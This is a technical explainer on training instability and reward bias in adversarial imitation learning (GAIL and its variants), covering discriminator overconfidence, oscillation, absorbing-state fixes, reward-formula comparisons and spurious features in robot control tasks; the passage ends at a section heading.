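A GAIL learner can reach the expert's level and then lose it. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) tested GAIL-DAC, a version of GAIL from Kostrikov and colleagues that reuses old data. On the simulated Reacher arm, its score kept spiking even after it had matched the expert, and on Walker the score rose and fell throughout training. A researcher with a benchmark score can keep the best policy from such a run, but a GAIL user who has only demonstrations and no true reward may not know which policy that was.

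Reinforcement learning is noisy even with a fixed reward. GAIL adds to the instability because the discriminator can become too accurate, the reward changes while the policy is learning from it, and the two networks can cycle instead of converging.

### A discriminator that is too accurate

Suppose the expert's walking robot always holds its torso 1.00 m above the floor, while the learner's torso is at 0.90 m. A flexible discriminator can separate the two perfectly, so its output D is close to 0 for everything the learner does, and so is the reward −log(1 − D). If the learner improves to 0.95 m, the discriminator can still separate them perfectly, and the reward hardly rises. The Jensen-Shannon divergence likewise stays at its maximum of 0.693 until the two distributions overlap.

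A constant reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. The policy gradient averages ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a). If Q is the same for every action, that average is zero, because raising one action's probability means lowering the others', and any gradient estimated from samples is only noise.

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues met this problem when they extended GAIL to recordings that mixed several skills (*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, 2017). They describe high discriminator accuracy as the first sign that training has become unstable. Adding Gaussian noise to the discriminator's inputs, and reducing it as the policy improved, helped them most. In the torso example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m would limit the discriminator's best possible accuracy to 84% when the learner is at 0.90 m, 69% at 0.95 m and 54% at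 0.99 m. The reward then reflects the learner's progress, but the noise has to shrink later because it also hides small differences.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, measured how easily a discriminator learns to separate the learner's motions perfectly from the expert's. They used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a descendant of GAIL for simulated characters, whose discriminator sees pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. They trained a humanoid to walk from 74 motion-capture clips, froze the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 iterations the discriminator was 100% accurate, even against the policy trained on 5 million samples, and its output for the learner's motions fell rapidly to zero.

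The danger of a perfect discriminator is probably smaller in ordinary training, where the policy changes before the discriminator can become perfect. Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do, and suggest that the changing inputs may protect them. They also cite a theorem that a perfect discriminator can have zero gradient with respect to its inputs, which would stop an image generator from learning. GAIL doesn't use this gradient, so a perfect discriminator harms it instead by giving nearby states the same reward.

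The reward formula affects how flat the signal becomes. If D rises from 0.001 to 0.002, −log(1 − D) rises by only 0.001, while log D rises by 0.69. However, log D has no lower limit, so an overconfident discriminator can produce huge negative rewards.

### A reward that keeps changing

Diwan and colleagues point out that the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current learner, so its output is often arbitrary in states that neither of them visits. A policy update can take the learner into such states, where a misleading reward may push it further in the wrong direction before the discriminator has trained on them. The network that predicts future reward also goes out of date, because it learned from scores from an earlier version of the discriminator.

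To test how unstable the reward is, Diwan and colleagues trained AMP on humanoid walking for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then froze the policy, kept training the discriminator, and recorded the rewards over several runs. The rewards varied a great deal even though the policy was fixed, and their range differed widely between the three stopping points. They varied less when the policy had trained for longer, which fits the idea that the discriminator receives fewer unfamiliar states as the learner approaches the expert.

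The test is suggestive but limited. A discriminator that keeps training against a frozen policy can get better at rejecting it than it would if the policy were also improving. The test also lacked a comparison with the variation that a fixed reward would show over the same runs.

Diwan and colleagues' method, NEAR, removes the contest between policy and discriminator. Before any reinforcement learning, it adds different amounts of Gaussian noise to the demonstrations and trains a network to recover the originals, so the learner's behaviour never enters the training data for the reward. This gives an *energy function*, which in their version is higher for motions closer to the expert's and can serve as a reward. Heavy noise gives a useful signal far from the expert's data, while light noise gives a more precise one nearby. Reinforcement learning starts with the heaviest of 50 noise levels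 and moves to lighter ones as the policy's return improves.

The table gives the average error in body position, in metres, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Motion (number of clips) | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
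| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR performed about as well as AMP on walking and running but clearly worse with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of modeling the expert's whole distribution from little data, whereas a discriminator only has to classify. NEAR's motions were closer than AMP's to the expert's smoothness on four of the six tasks.

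Surprisingly, NEAR's error varied more from run to run than AMP's on five of the six motions, so removing the adversary did not make the result more predictable. One likely reason is that NEAR's reward isn't fixed either. It changes whenever the noise level does, and Diwan and colleagues report that the return often dropped at those points.

### How the two networks can circle

Adversarial training can fail to converge even when the discriminator's signal is smooth and pushes the generator in the right direction. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) demonstrates this in a model with two variables, the *Dirac-GAN*. Every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator has a single weight, ψ, and its log-odds that a number x came from the generator are ψx. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ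 = 0, where the generator's output matches the data and the discriminator can't tell them apart.

Close to that point, with the usual GAN loss, training changes the variables at these rates:

dθ/dt = −ψ/2 and dψ/dt = θ/2

Suppose θ starts positive. The discriminator raises ψ to mark positive numbers as fake, and this pushes θ down. When θ reaches 0, the imitation is perfect, but ψ is at its largest, so θ continues past 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope to push θ back up, and θ overshoots 0 again from the negative side.

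Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant if the training steps are infinitely small, so θ and ψ circle the resting point without getting closer. With finite steps and simultaneous updates, the pair spirals outwards, and each step of size h multiplies its distance from the resting point by about √(1 + h²/4). With h = 0.2, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step but by 64% over 100 steps, or about one and a half circuits. With alternating updates, which GAIL uses, the pair stays on a stable cycle as long as the steps aren't too large.

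Something similar can happen to a policy. In the earlier example, the expert chooses action A 80% of the time. If the discriminator lags behind, it will still reward A when the learner passes 80%, and the learner will overshoot.

Earlier work proved that GAN training settles rather than circles if it starts near the solution, the learning rates are small, and the real and generated data are both spread smoothly over the same region. The Dirac-GAN is the opposite extreme, where each distribution is a single point. Robot data are probably somewhere in between. While a foot is on the floor, for example, the height of the torso largely follows from the joint angles, so realistic observations fill only a thin slice of the observation space. The discriminator can then keep a steep slope at right angles to that slice without losing accuracy, and the slope pushes the learner off the slice. Even if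 the slice has some thickness, Mescheder and colleagues note that convergence may require impractically small learning rates.

A *gradient penalty* charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ, so one can subtract κψ²/2 from the discriminator's objective, where κ is the strength of the penalty. The second equation becomes

dψ/dt = θ/2 − κψ

and θ² + ψ² now falls at the rate 2κψ² instead of staying constant. The penalty works like friction on a pendulum. With κ = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the distance from the resting point shrinks by about 5% per step, to roughly 1% of its starting value after 100 steps. Too much friction is also a problem. Above κ = 1 the swings disappear but the approach slows down, and at κ = 2 it is only about a quarter as fast as at κ = 1.

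*Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) describes the Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty as globally convergent, meaning that it settles from any starting point. For more general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove only local convergence. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a review of GAN theory, notes that this result requires small learning rates. The result also requires a penalty that pulls the slope towards 0. WGAN-GP, a GAN variant, pulls the slope towards 1 and does not make the Dirac-GAN converge, because the slope ψ has to be 0 at the resting point.

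None of these proofs covers GAIL directly, because an image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, while a GAIL policy learns from noisy reward estimates gathered by running it in a simulator. The proofs still explain why a penalty on the discriminator alone can stabilize both networks.

### Making the expert a resting point

Luo and colleagues ask whether GAIL training would stay at a perfect imitation if it got there. At that point, as shown earlier, D is ½ everywhere and the reward is constant, but any entropy bonus still favours more random actions. The learner therefore drifts away unless the expert already acts as randomly as possible, and they conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert.

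The drift can be very small. In the single-choice example, with the best possible discriminator, minimising Ho and Ermon's objective with λ = 0.001 gives a learner that picks A about 79.96% of the time, compared with the expert's 80%. With λ = 0.01, it picks A about 79.6% of the time. Training therefore still has a resting point, slightly away from the expert's policy, and the theorem does not show that training will oscillate around it.

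The theorem also requires λ to be above zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that setting λ = 0 makes the expert a resting point again, though they consider the entropy term essential for exploration and preventing overfitting. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on every task except Reacher, so the argument does not apply to most of the 2016 results. It probably doesn't explain the swings in GAIL-DAC either, since that method normally trains its policy with TD3, which has no entropy bonus.

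Luo and colleagues take their remedy from control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system to a chosen state and keep it there. They add a *control term* to each network's training. For the discriminator, the term is −k(D − ½), which pulls D towards ½ with strength k. For the policy, the term cancels the effect of the entropy bonus at the point where the learner matches the expert. They prove that, if the terms have suitable strengths, the system is *asymptotically stable*, so a learner and discriminator that start close enough to the desired state will converge to it.

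The proof covers only a "one-step" version of GAIL, in which the policy does not affect which states come up. Each state-action pair then has its own two equations, one for D and one for the action's probability. These equations let each probability change independently, although the probabilities in a state must add up to 1. Even a constant reward therefore pushes all of them up, and the control term has to cancel that effect too.

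The policy's control term requires the expert's action probabilities, which GAIL is supposed to learn. The practical version, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's term. It subtracts (k/2)(D − ½)², averaged over the expert's data and the learner's, from the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues say that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting. It omits the policy's term, which made the expert an equilibrium. In the one-step equations, the policy's term is enough for stability by itself, and the discriminator's term only adds damping.

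C-GAIL's success is therefore better evidence for damping the discriminator than for the theorem. With k = 10, the discriminator's best output for an expert pair that the learner never produces is about 0.65, not 1, so it can't become fully confident. With k = 1, the penalty is too weak to prevent full confidence and only delays it. Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10, and with all three values the learner generally reached the expert's level sooner and with smaller swings than with plain GAIL.

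The first test added the penalty to GAIL-DAC, using four demonstrations and five random seeds. With the penalty, GAIL-DAC learned about five times as fast on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. The swings in its score were less than a third as large on Walker and about a tenth as large on Ant. By the end of training, the distance between the learner's and the expert's visited states was less than half as large on all five tasks.

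They also added it to the original GAIL. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | C-GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 ± 110 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 | 1,937 ± 227 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,465 ± 162 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 | 3,465 ± 151 |
| Hopper | 2,631 ± 19 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 | 2,830 ± 265 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 | 298 ± 1 |
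| Walker | 2,631 ± 112 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 | 2,672 ± 95 |

Only Ant shows a large gain in the average. The reduction in spread is much more impressive, and it may matter more than a slightly higher mean to someone who can't check the true reward. However, the tasks were easy, since cloning matched or exceeded the expert's average on four of the five.

### Half a million training runs

Most papers on stability test one new idea with the other settings fixed, so it is hard to tell whether the idea or the settings made the difference. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varied more than 50 choices together and trained over 500,000 agents. Five of their ten tasks were simulated walking and running, and the other five used a five-fingered robot hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. A program supplied the demonstrations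 for eight tasks, and people supplied them for second versions of the door and hammer tasks. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept.

The main experiments used settings drawn independently at random. Each option for a setting was judged by the 95th percentile of the scores it achieved, roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. Scores were averaged over the whole of training, so they favoured fast learning and did not measure stability separately.

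*Regularisers* restrict the discriminator to stop it overfitting. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer can magnify the difference between two inputs, did best overall. Gradient penalties were only slightly worse, but so were weight decay and *dropout*, two standard tools from supervised learning. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, regularisation made little or no difference once the other settings were good. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* had concluded that methods that reuse old data need a gradient penalty, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same kinds of tasks without one.

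Lowering the discriminator's learning rate can partly replace regularisation. With no regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. With spectral normalisation, a gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay, the discriminator's learning rate mattered much less. An experiment that compares regularisers at a single learning rate could therefore easily misidentify the best one.

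Dirac-GAN theory did not reliably predict which gradient penalty would work better. A penalty that pulled the slope towards 1 did slightly better than one that pulled it towards 0 in most environments, but 0 was much better for hammering from human demonstrations.

*Observation normalisation*, which rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Depending on the task, it could help or hurt a lot, and so could the choice between fixing the scale from the demonstrations and updating it from the learner's data. Papers can easily omit such details, which makes it hard to tell why one published method beats another.

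Training the discriminator on as much of the learner's past data as possible, not just the latest batch, also helped. This may be because old data keep the discriminator trained on the learner's earlier mistakes, leaving fewer states where its output is arbitrary.

Policies initialized with behavioral cloning soon got worse here too, and the initialization helped very little overall in most environments. Orsini and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward-predicting network as well as the discriminator, since both started from random weights.

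Orsini and colleagues also compared formulas for converting the discriminator's log-odds, ℓ = log D − log(1 − D), into a reward. With the best possible discriminator, ℓ is the logarithm of how many times as often the expert visits a state-action pair as the learner does. The table shows the reward each formula gives. The last row is a newer formula, discussed below.

| Formula | ℓ = −2 (D = 0.12) | ℓ = −1 (D = 0.27) | ℓ = 0 (D = 0.50) | ℓ = 1 (D = 0.73) | ℓ = 2 (D = 0.88) |
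|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| AIRL, ℓ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| log D | −2.13 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| FAIRL, −ℓe^ℓ | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | −2.72 | −14.78 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

FAIRL, which is designed to minimise a different divergence, did much worse than the others, probably because its exponential term can become very large. AIRL's formula was best with synthetic demonstrations, and log D was a close second. These rankings apply when the program represents the end of an episode with an explicit absorbing state. Without one, GAIL's formula did much better than the others on tasks with variable-length episodes, largely because a reward that is always positive encourages the agent to stay alive. The next section covers that problem.

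### Why human demonstrations change the ranking

Several of these results changed when the demonstrations came from people. On the door and hammer tasks, regularisation became more important, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. Hiding the actions from the discriminator usually hurt performance with synthetic demonstrations but helped with human ones. GAIL's reward formula, which had done worse than AIRL's with synthetic demonstrations, did better with human ones.

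Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. A person may pause to think before acting, so the same state can be followed by either a long wait or a decisive movement. The human demonstrators also chose when to stop, while the learner had to continue for exactly 200 steps. If the learner has to stretch or compress a movement to fit, it can't reproduce the person's speed, and a discriminator that sees the actions can always detect the difference.

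When the learner cannot match the expert exactly, the penalty differs between GAIL's reward formula and AIRL's. GAIL's formula corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded, so no single mismatch can dominate. AIRL's corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state that the expert never does. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why GAIL's formula works better with human data.

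Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and some of the hammer demonstrations may have been failures. Still, the reversal is a serious reason for caution about the rest of the literature on stability, because C-GAIL's tests, like Ho and Ermon's, used only synthetic experts.

### Searching for a better reward formula

People derived the older reward formulas from known divergences. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for one. The search started with the formulas for GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and log D, written as code. The model received pairs of formulas with their scores and combined them into new candidates. The program then trained a policy with each candidate and scored the candidate by how far the policy's behaviour was from the expert's. The best candidates became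 the parents of the next generation.

The search tested 200 formulas in three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The winner, which Chirra and colleagues call DAIL, was

r(ℓ) = ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

where sigmoid(ℓ) is simply D. Unlike the older formulas, it always lies between 0 and 1. It also gives almost nothing for poor behaviour. At ℓ = −2, where the learner visits a pair about seven times as often as the expert does, GAIL still pays 18% of the reward for a perfect match, while DAIL pays less than 1%.

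During training, most of the learner's pairs had ℓ between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching down to about −2 that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. They think DAIL works because its reward rises steeply where most of the pairs lie and is almost zero in the tail. Using only sigmoid(ℓ) or only ½(tanh(ℓ) + 1) as the reward gave worse results. A second search on the same game found formulas of very similar shape, so the first result was probably not a fluke.

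On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on two other simplified Atari games. Across five simulated robot tasks, it had the highest mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. DAIL's formula does not correspond to any standard divergence between the learner and the expert, so it has no theoretical guarantee.

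The advantage also depended on the regulariser. The next table gives average scores over the three games, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

| Discriminator regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus on D | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

DAIL was clearly ahead in the main experiments, which used a gradient penalty. But GAIL with no regulariser did as well as DAIL with a gradient penalty. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' study, was by far the worst for GAIL on these games, even though Chirra and colleagues took its settings from that study. The formula and the regulariser therefore have to suit each other and the task, and a user without the true reward can't easily check whether they do.

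## How do episode endings distort the learned reward?

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so a learner can't lower its total reward by prolonging an episode, even if it behaves very differently from the expert. With the alternative, log D, which is never positive, each extra step lowers the total reward, and ending the episode early avoids that loss. Kostrikov and colleagues described this bias in 2018 and designed Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) partly to remove it.

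Episode endings bias the reward because every step after the end implicitly counts as zero. When a walking robot falls over, for example, the program stops the episode and adds up only the rewards so far. The zero is not learned from the demonstrations, but it affects which behavior earns the most reward. If all the other rewards are positive, the robot earns more by prolonging the episode, and if they are all negative, it earns more by ending the episode early.

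### A learner that profits from delay

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states: state 1, state 2 and a goal. State 1 leads only to state 2. From state 2, the learner can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. Suppose the learner goes back once before finishing, so that it takes four steps. The best discriminator then gives these rewards:

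| Step | Expert's share | Learner's share | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.667 | 1.099 |

(The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards because it uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

With γ = 0.99, the two routes return

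direct: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

one loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The discriminator correctly assigns zero reward to the step back, but going back lets the learner collect 0.693 a second time. With these rewards, the direct route would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73. A learner that circled forever would collect a discounted total of 34.8.

Updating the discriminator hardly helps. The step from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, however many times the learner circles, so the reward for that step stays at 0.693. The reward for reaching the goal rises only logarithmically as the learner gets there less often. It is 4.62 for a learner that circles 100 times per episode, but it would have to exceed 34.5 for finishing to be the better choice.

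### Why the theory escapes the problem

Ho and Ermon's theory uses an infinite horizon. If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* relies on this when it drops a constant from its learned reward. When episodes can end, the same constant changes the return more for policies with longer episodes.

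The problem therefore comes from cutting the episode short without accounting for the time afterwards. In their published abstract, Kostrikov and colleagues attribute it to "inadequate handling of absorbing states" in standard implementations of environments. According to the blog post *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods & Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a reviewer had made much the same point about the submission.

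### A learned reward for the absorbing state

DAC adds an absorbing state to the end of each finished episode, in both the demonstrations and the learner's data. It represents this state as a list of zeros with one extra input set to 1. The discriminator classifies the absorbing state like any other, so the state gets a learned reward instead of an automatic zero. The return from the last real step, T, becomes

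r(s_T, a_T) + γ/(1 − γ) · r(absorbing)

With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards from the absorbing state add up to 99 times its reward for a single step. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting this sum directly was much less stable than training the value network to estimate it from recorded absorbing steps.

In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator is trained on the full discounted occupancy measures, including the time after the goal. The optimal discriminator then gives a reward of 0.409 for the step from state 1 to state 2, 0 for the step back, and 0.703 for the step to the goal and each step after it. The direct route now has a return of 70.03, and the loop has a return of 69.05. Looping no longer increases the return because it delays the 0.703 rewards.

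AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), also needs the absorbing-state repair, even though it can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the learner can avoid more of them by falling over and ending the episode. If the expert seldom falls, a discriminator trained with the absorbing state gives that state a negative reward too, so falling no longer avoids the negative rewards.

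Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach a given block as quickly as possible or push one block up against another. People wearing virtual reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

*Submission for issue #63*, by the GitHub user vluzko (2019), reports an attempt to reproduce the paper, with mixed results. According to its reviewers, the attempt matched DAC's performance on two of four MuJoCo tasks but failed to reproduce a figure about the reward functions. It used only one random seed, so it is weak evidence either way. Other researchers have since found the bias in their own tests.

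### How much of a score is imitation?

In the result most awkward for the earlier literature, Kostrikov and colleagues left the discriminator untrained and fixed D at ½ for every state-action pair on Hopper. The learner received a reward of 0.693 per step whatever it did, and used no demonstrations. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward is enough to teach it to stay up.

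Some of GAIL's lead over cloning on such tasks may therefore come from the rule that ends the episode, which cloning cannot use. The learned reward still matters, because GAIL matched the expert on Hopper, while training with the constant reward fell far short of the expert. But a score well above cloning's does not by itself show that the learner got much from the demonstrations.

The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation learning algorithms, recommends a stricter solution, which is to give all episodes the same fixed length. It explains that designers choose termination conditions by hand to mark success or failure, so the conditions leak information about the true reward. In CartPole and MountainCar, two of the classic tasks in Ho and Ermon's experiments, an algorithm only has to learn the sign of the reward. DAC's fix lets every algorithm exploit this information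 equally well but doesn't remove it. By default, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length.

Even the direction of the bias can depend on the implementation. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the three-state example into two tests of at most ten steps. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so the learner should prolong episodes in the first and end them early in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third did the reverse. Freire and colleagues mostly kept the default settings and ran 15 seeds, so an ordinary user might get similar results. Someone who ran only one of the tests could have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or that it doesn't work at all.

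### Neutral rewards

Positive rewards encourage the agent to stay in the environment, and negative rewards encourage it to end the episode by any available means. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

One analysis uses an idealised discriminator that gives a reward R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. Just before the final step, an agent that finishes the episode earns R. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, it earns γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This is at least R when γ is about 0.618 or higher.

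Their remedy is a *neutral* reward, which can be positive or negative, computed with AIRL's formula. If a wrong action now earns −R, alternating earns −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ). This is always negative, so finishing is always better.

Jena and colleagues compared the formulas on five small grid worlds, using PPO and 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. In the other three, failure can also end it early. GoToDoor ends when the learner opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the learner opens the blue door, which counts as success only if the red door is already open. DistShift ends when the learner reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives the share of successful episodes, from 20 episodes for each of three seeds.

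| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, +0.693 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, −0.693 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC, fresh data only | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

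GAIL's usual reward failed on almost every task, while a constant penalty solved the Empty task without any demonstrations. The neutral reward did best, though its lead over log D is small for a comparison with only three seeds.

DAC's 26% on GoToDoor is about what opening a door at random would achieve. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single absorbing state, which is the same after a right ending and a wrong one. If most of the return comes from that state, it depends little on how the learner got there. In principle the discriminator can still penalise the step that opens the wrong door, since the expert never takes it, but that penalty is counted only once, while the absorbing reward is counted many times. The test used Jena and colleagues' own version of DAC, without its reuse of old data, so it is better evidence about the absorbing state than about the complete method.

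The neutral reward did much worse in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021), which tested eight reward formulas on six control tasks, using PPO and five demonstrations. The table shows scores for three of the formulas, where 1 is roughly the expert's score.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | Neutral | log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
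| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The choice of reward formula made almost no difference in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. In the other four tasks, an episode can end early when the robot fails, and only the positive reward worked reliably. Jena and colleagues assume that the learner can take the expert's action whenever doing so would increase its reward. An untrained walker can't do this, so it receives mostly negative rewards and does best by falling over to end the episode. Orsini and colleagues' much larger study also found that GAIL's formula worked better on tasks like these when there was no absorbing state.

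Making the reward always positive isn't sufficient either. Wang also tried e^D, which always lies between 1 and 2.72, and it scored about zero on Ant and 0.24 on Walker. Wang suspects that rewarding obviously wrong behaviour with at least 1 spoils the early stage of training. The reinforcement learning algorithm matters too, since the neutral reward did very well on BipedalWalker once TD3 replaced PPO. "Neutral" describes the range of the formula, so a user still has to know how episodes end before choosing it.

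### Learning from old data

DAC also reduces the amount of practice the learner needs. It keeps all of the learner's data in a *replay buffer*, instead of discarding it after each update, and trains both the discriminator and the policy on random samples from the buffer. It recomputes the reward for each sampled step with the latest discriminator, so the rewards aren't outdated. DAC updates the policy with TD3, which can learn from data that earlier policies produced.

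DAC reduced interaction roughly tenfold in tests with four demonstrations and ten seeds. The same reduction would shorten the physical robot's two weeks of practice to about a day and a half. It probably comes from the replay buffer rather than the absorbing state, because Jena and colleagues' version that didn't reuse old data learned more slowly than ordinary GAIL.

The drawback is that the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of every policy so far, instead of with the current learner. In the earlier example, the expert chooses action A 80% of the time. Suppose the learner has just reached 80% too, but half the buffer dates from when it chose A only 50% of the time. The buffer then contains 65% As, and the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.80 for A and 0.45 for B. The learner already matches the expert but still earns more by choosing A, so it starts to choose A more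 than 80% of the time.

The exact correction weights each old step by how likely it is under the current policy relative to the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates very noisy. They reported that DAC worked well without them. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, which shares two authors with the DAC paper, states that DAC does not guarantee a match with the expert, especially when the buffer is far from the current policy. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) makes the same point.

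Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, later proved that a learner can use a more cautious version of the shortcut and still converge. Over K rounds of training, it can reuse unweighted data from its most recent policies, provided the number of policies it draws on grows more slowly than √K. The policy must also change slowly, so that recent data still resemble its current behaviour. The benefit of more data then outweighs the error from the remaining mismatch. The proof also assumes finite states and actions, unlimited demonstrations and a policy update that uses a learned model of the environment. DAC meets none of these assumptions, and its buffer goes back to the start of training.

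## What does the discriminator use to tell expert from learner?

The discriminator can use any difference between the expert's data and the learner's, whether or not it matters for the task. A *spurious feature* is a difference that doesn't matter, such as brighter lighting when the expert was recorded. Early in training, the learner's behaviour is easy to tell from the expert's. As the learner improves, the differences in behaviour shrink, and the discriminator has to rely more on spurious features.

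### How a shortcut drowns out the task

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block, and the discriminator sees only single camera images. If behaviour and appearance vary independently, the best discriminator's log-odds, ℓ, are the sum of a behaviour part and an appearance part. Say the behaviour part is 0 for a good lift and −2 for a clumsy one. GAIL's reward is log(1 + e^ℓ), so if the appearance part is 0, the good lift earns 0.69 and the clumsy one 0.13.

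Now suppose the gripper looked slightly paler in the demonstrations, and this lowers ℓ by 5 for every image of the learner. The good lift then gets a reward of 0.0067 and the clumsy one 0.0009. The good lift's reward is still higher, but the gap has fallen from 0.57 to 0.006, and noise in reinforcement learning could easily hide a gap that small. AIRL's formula, which uses ℓ itself, would keep the gap of 2 in this example. A real discriminator might not learn that gap at all, though, because once it can classify every image by the gripper, its loss is close to zero and it gets little further training on lifting.

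Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that spurious features may do more harm in robot control than in GANs, because an image generator controls everything the discriminator sees and a robot learner doesn't. The learner can't, for example, repaint its gripper or choose where the blocks lie at the start.

### Unlearning what the starting scene gives away

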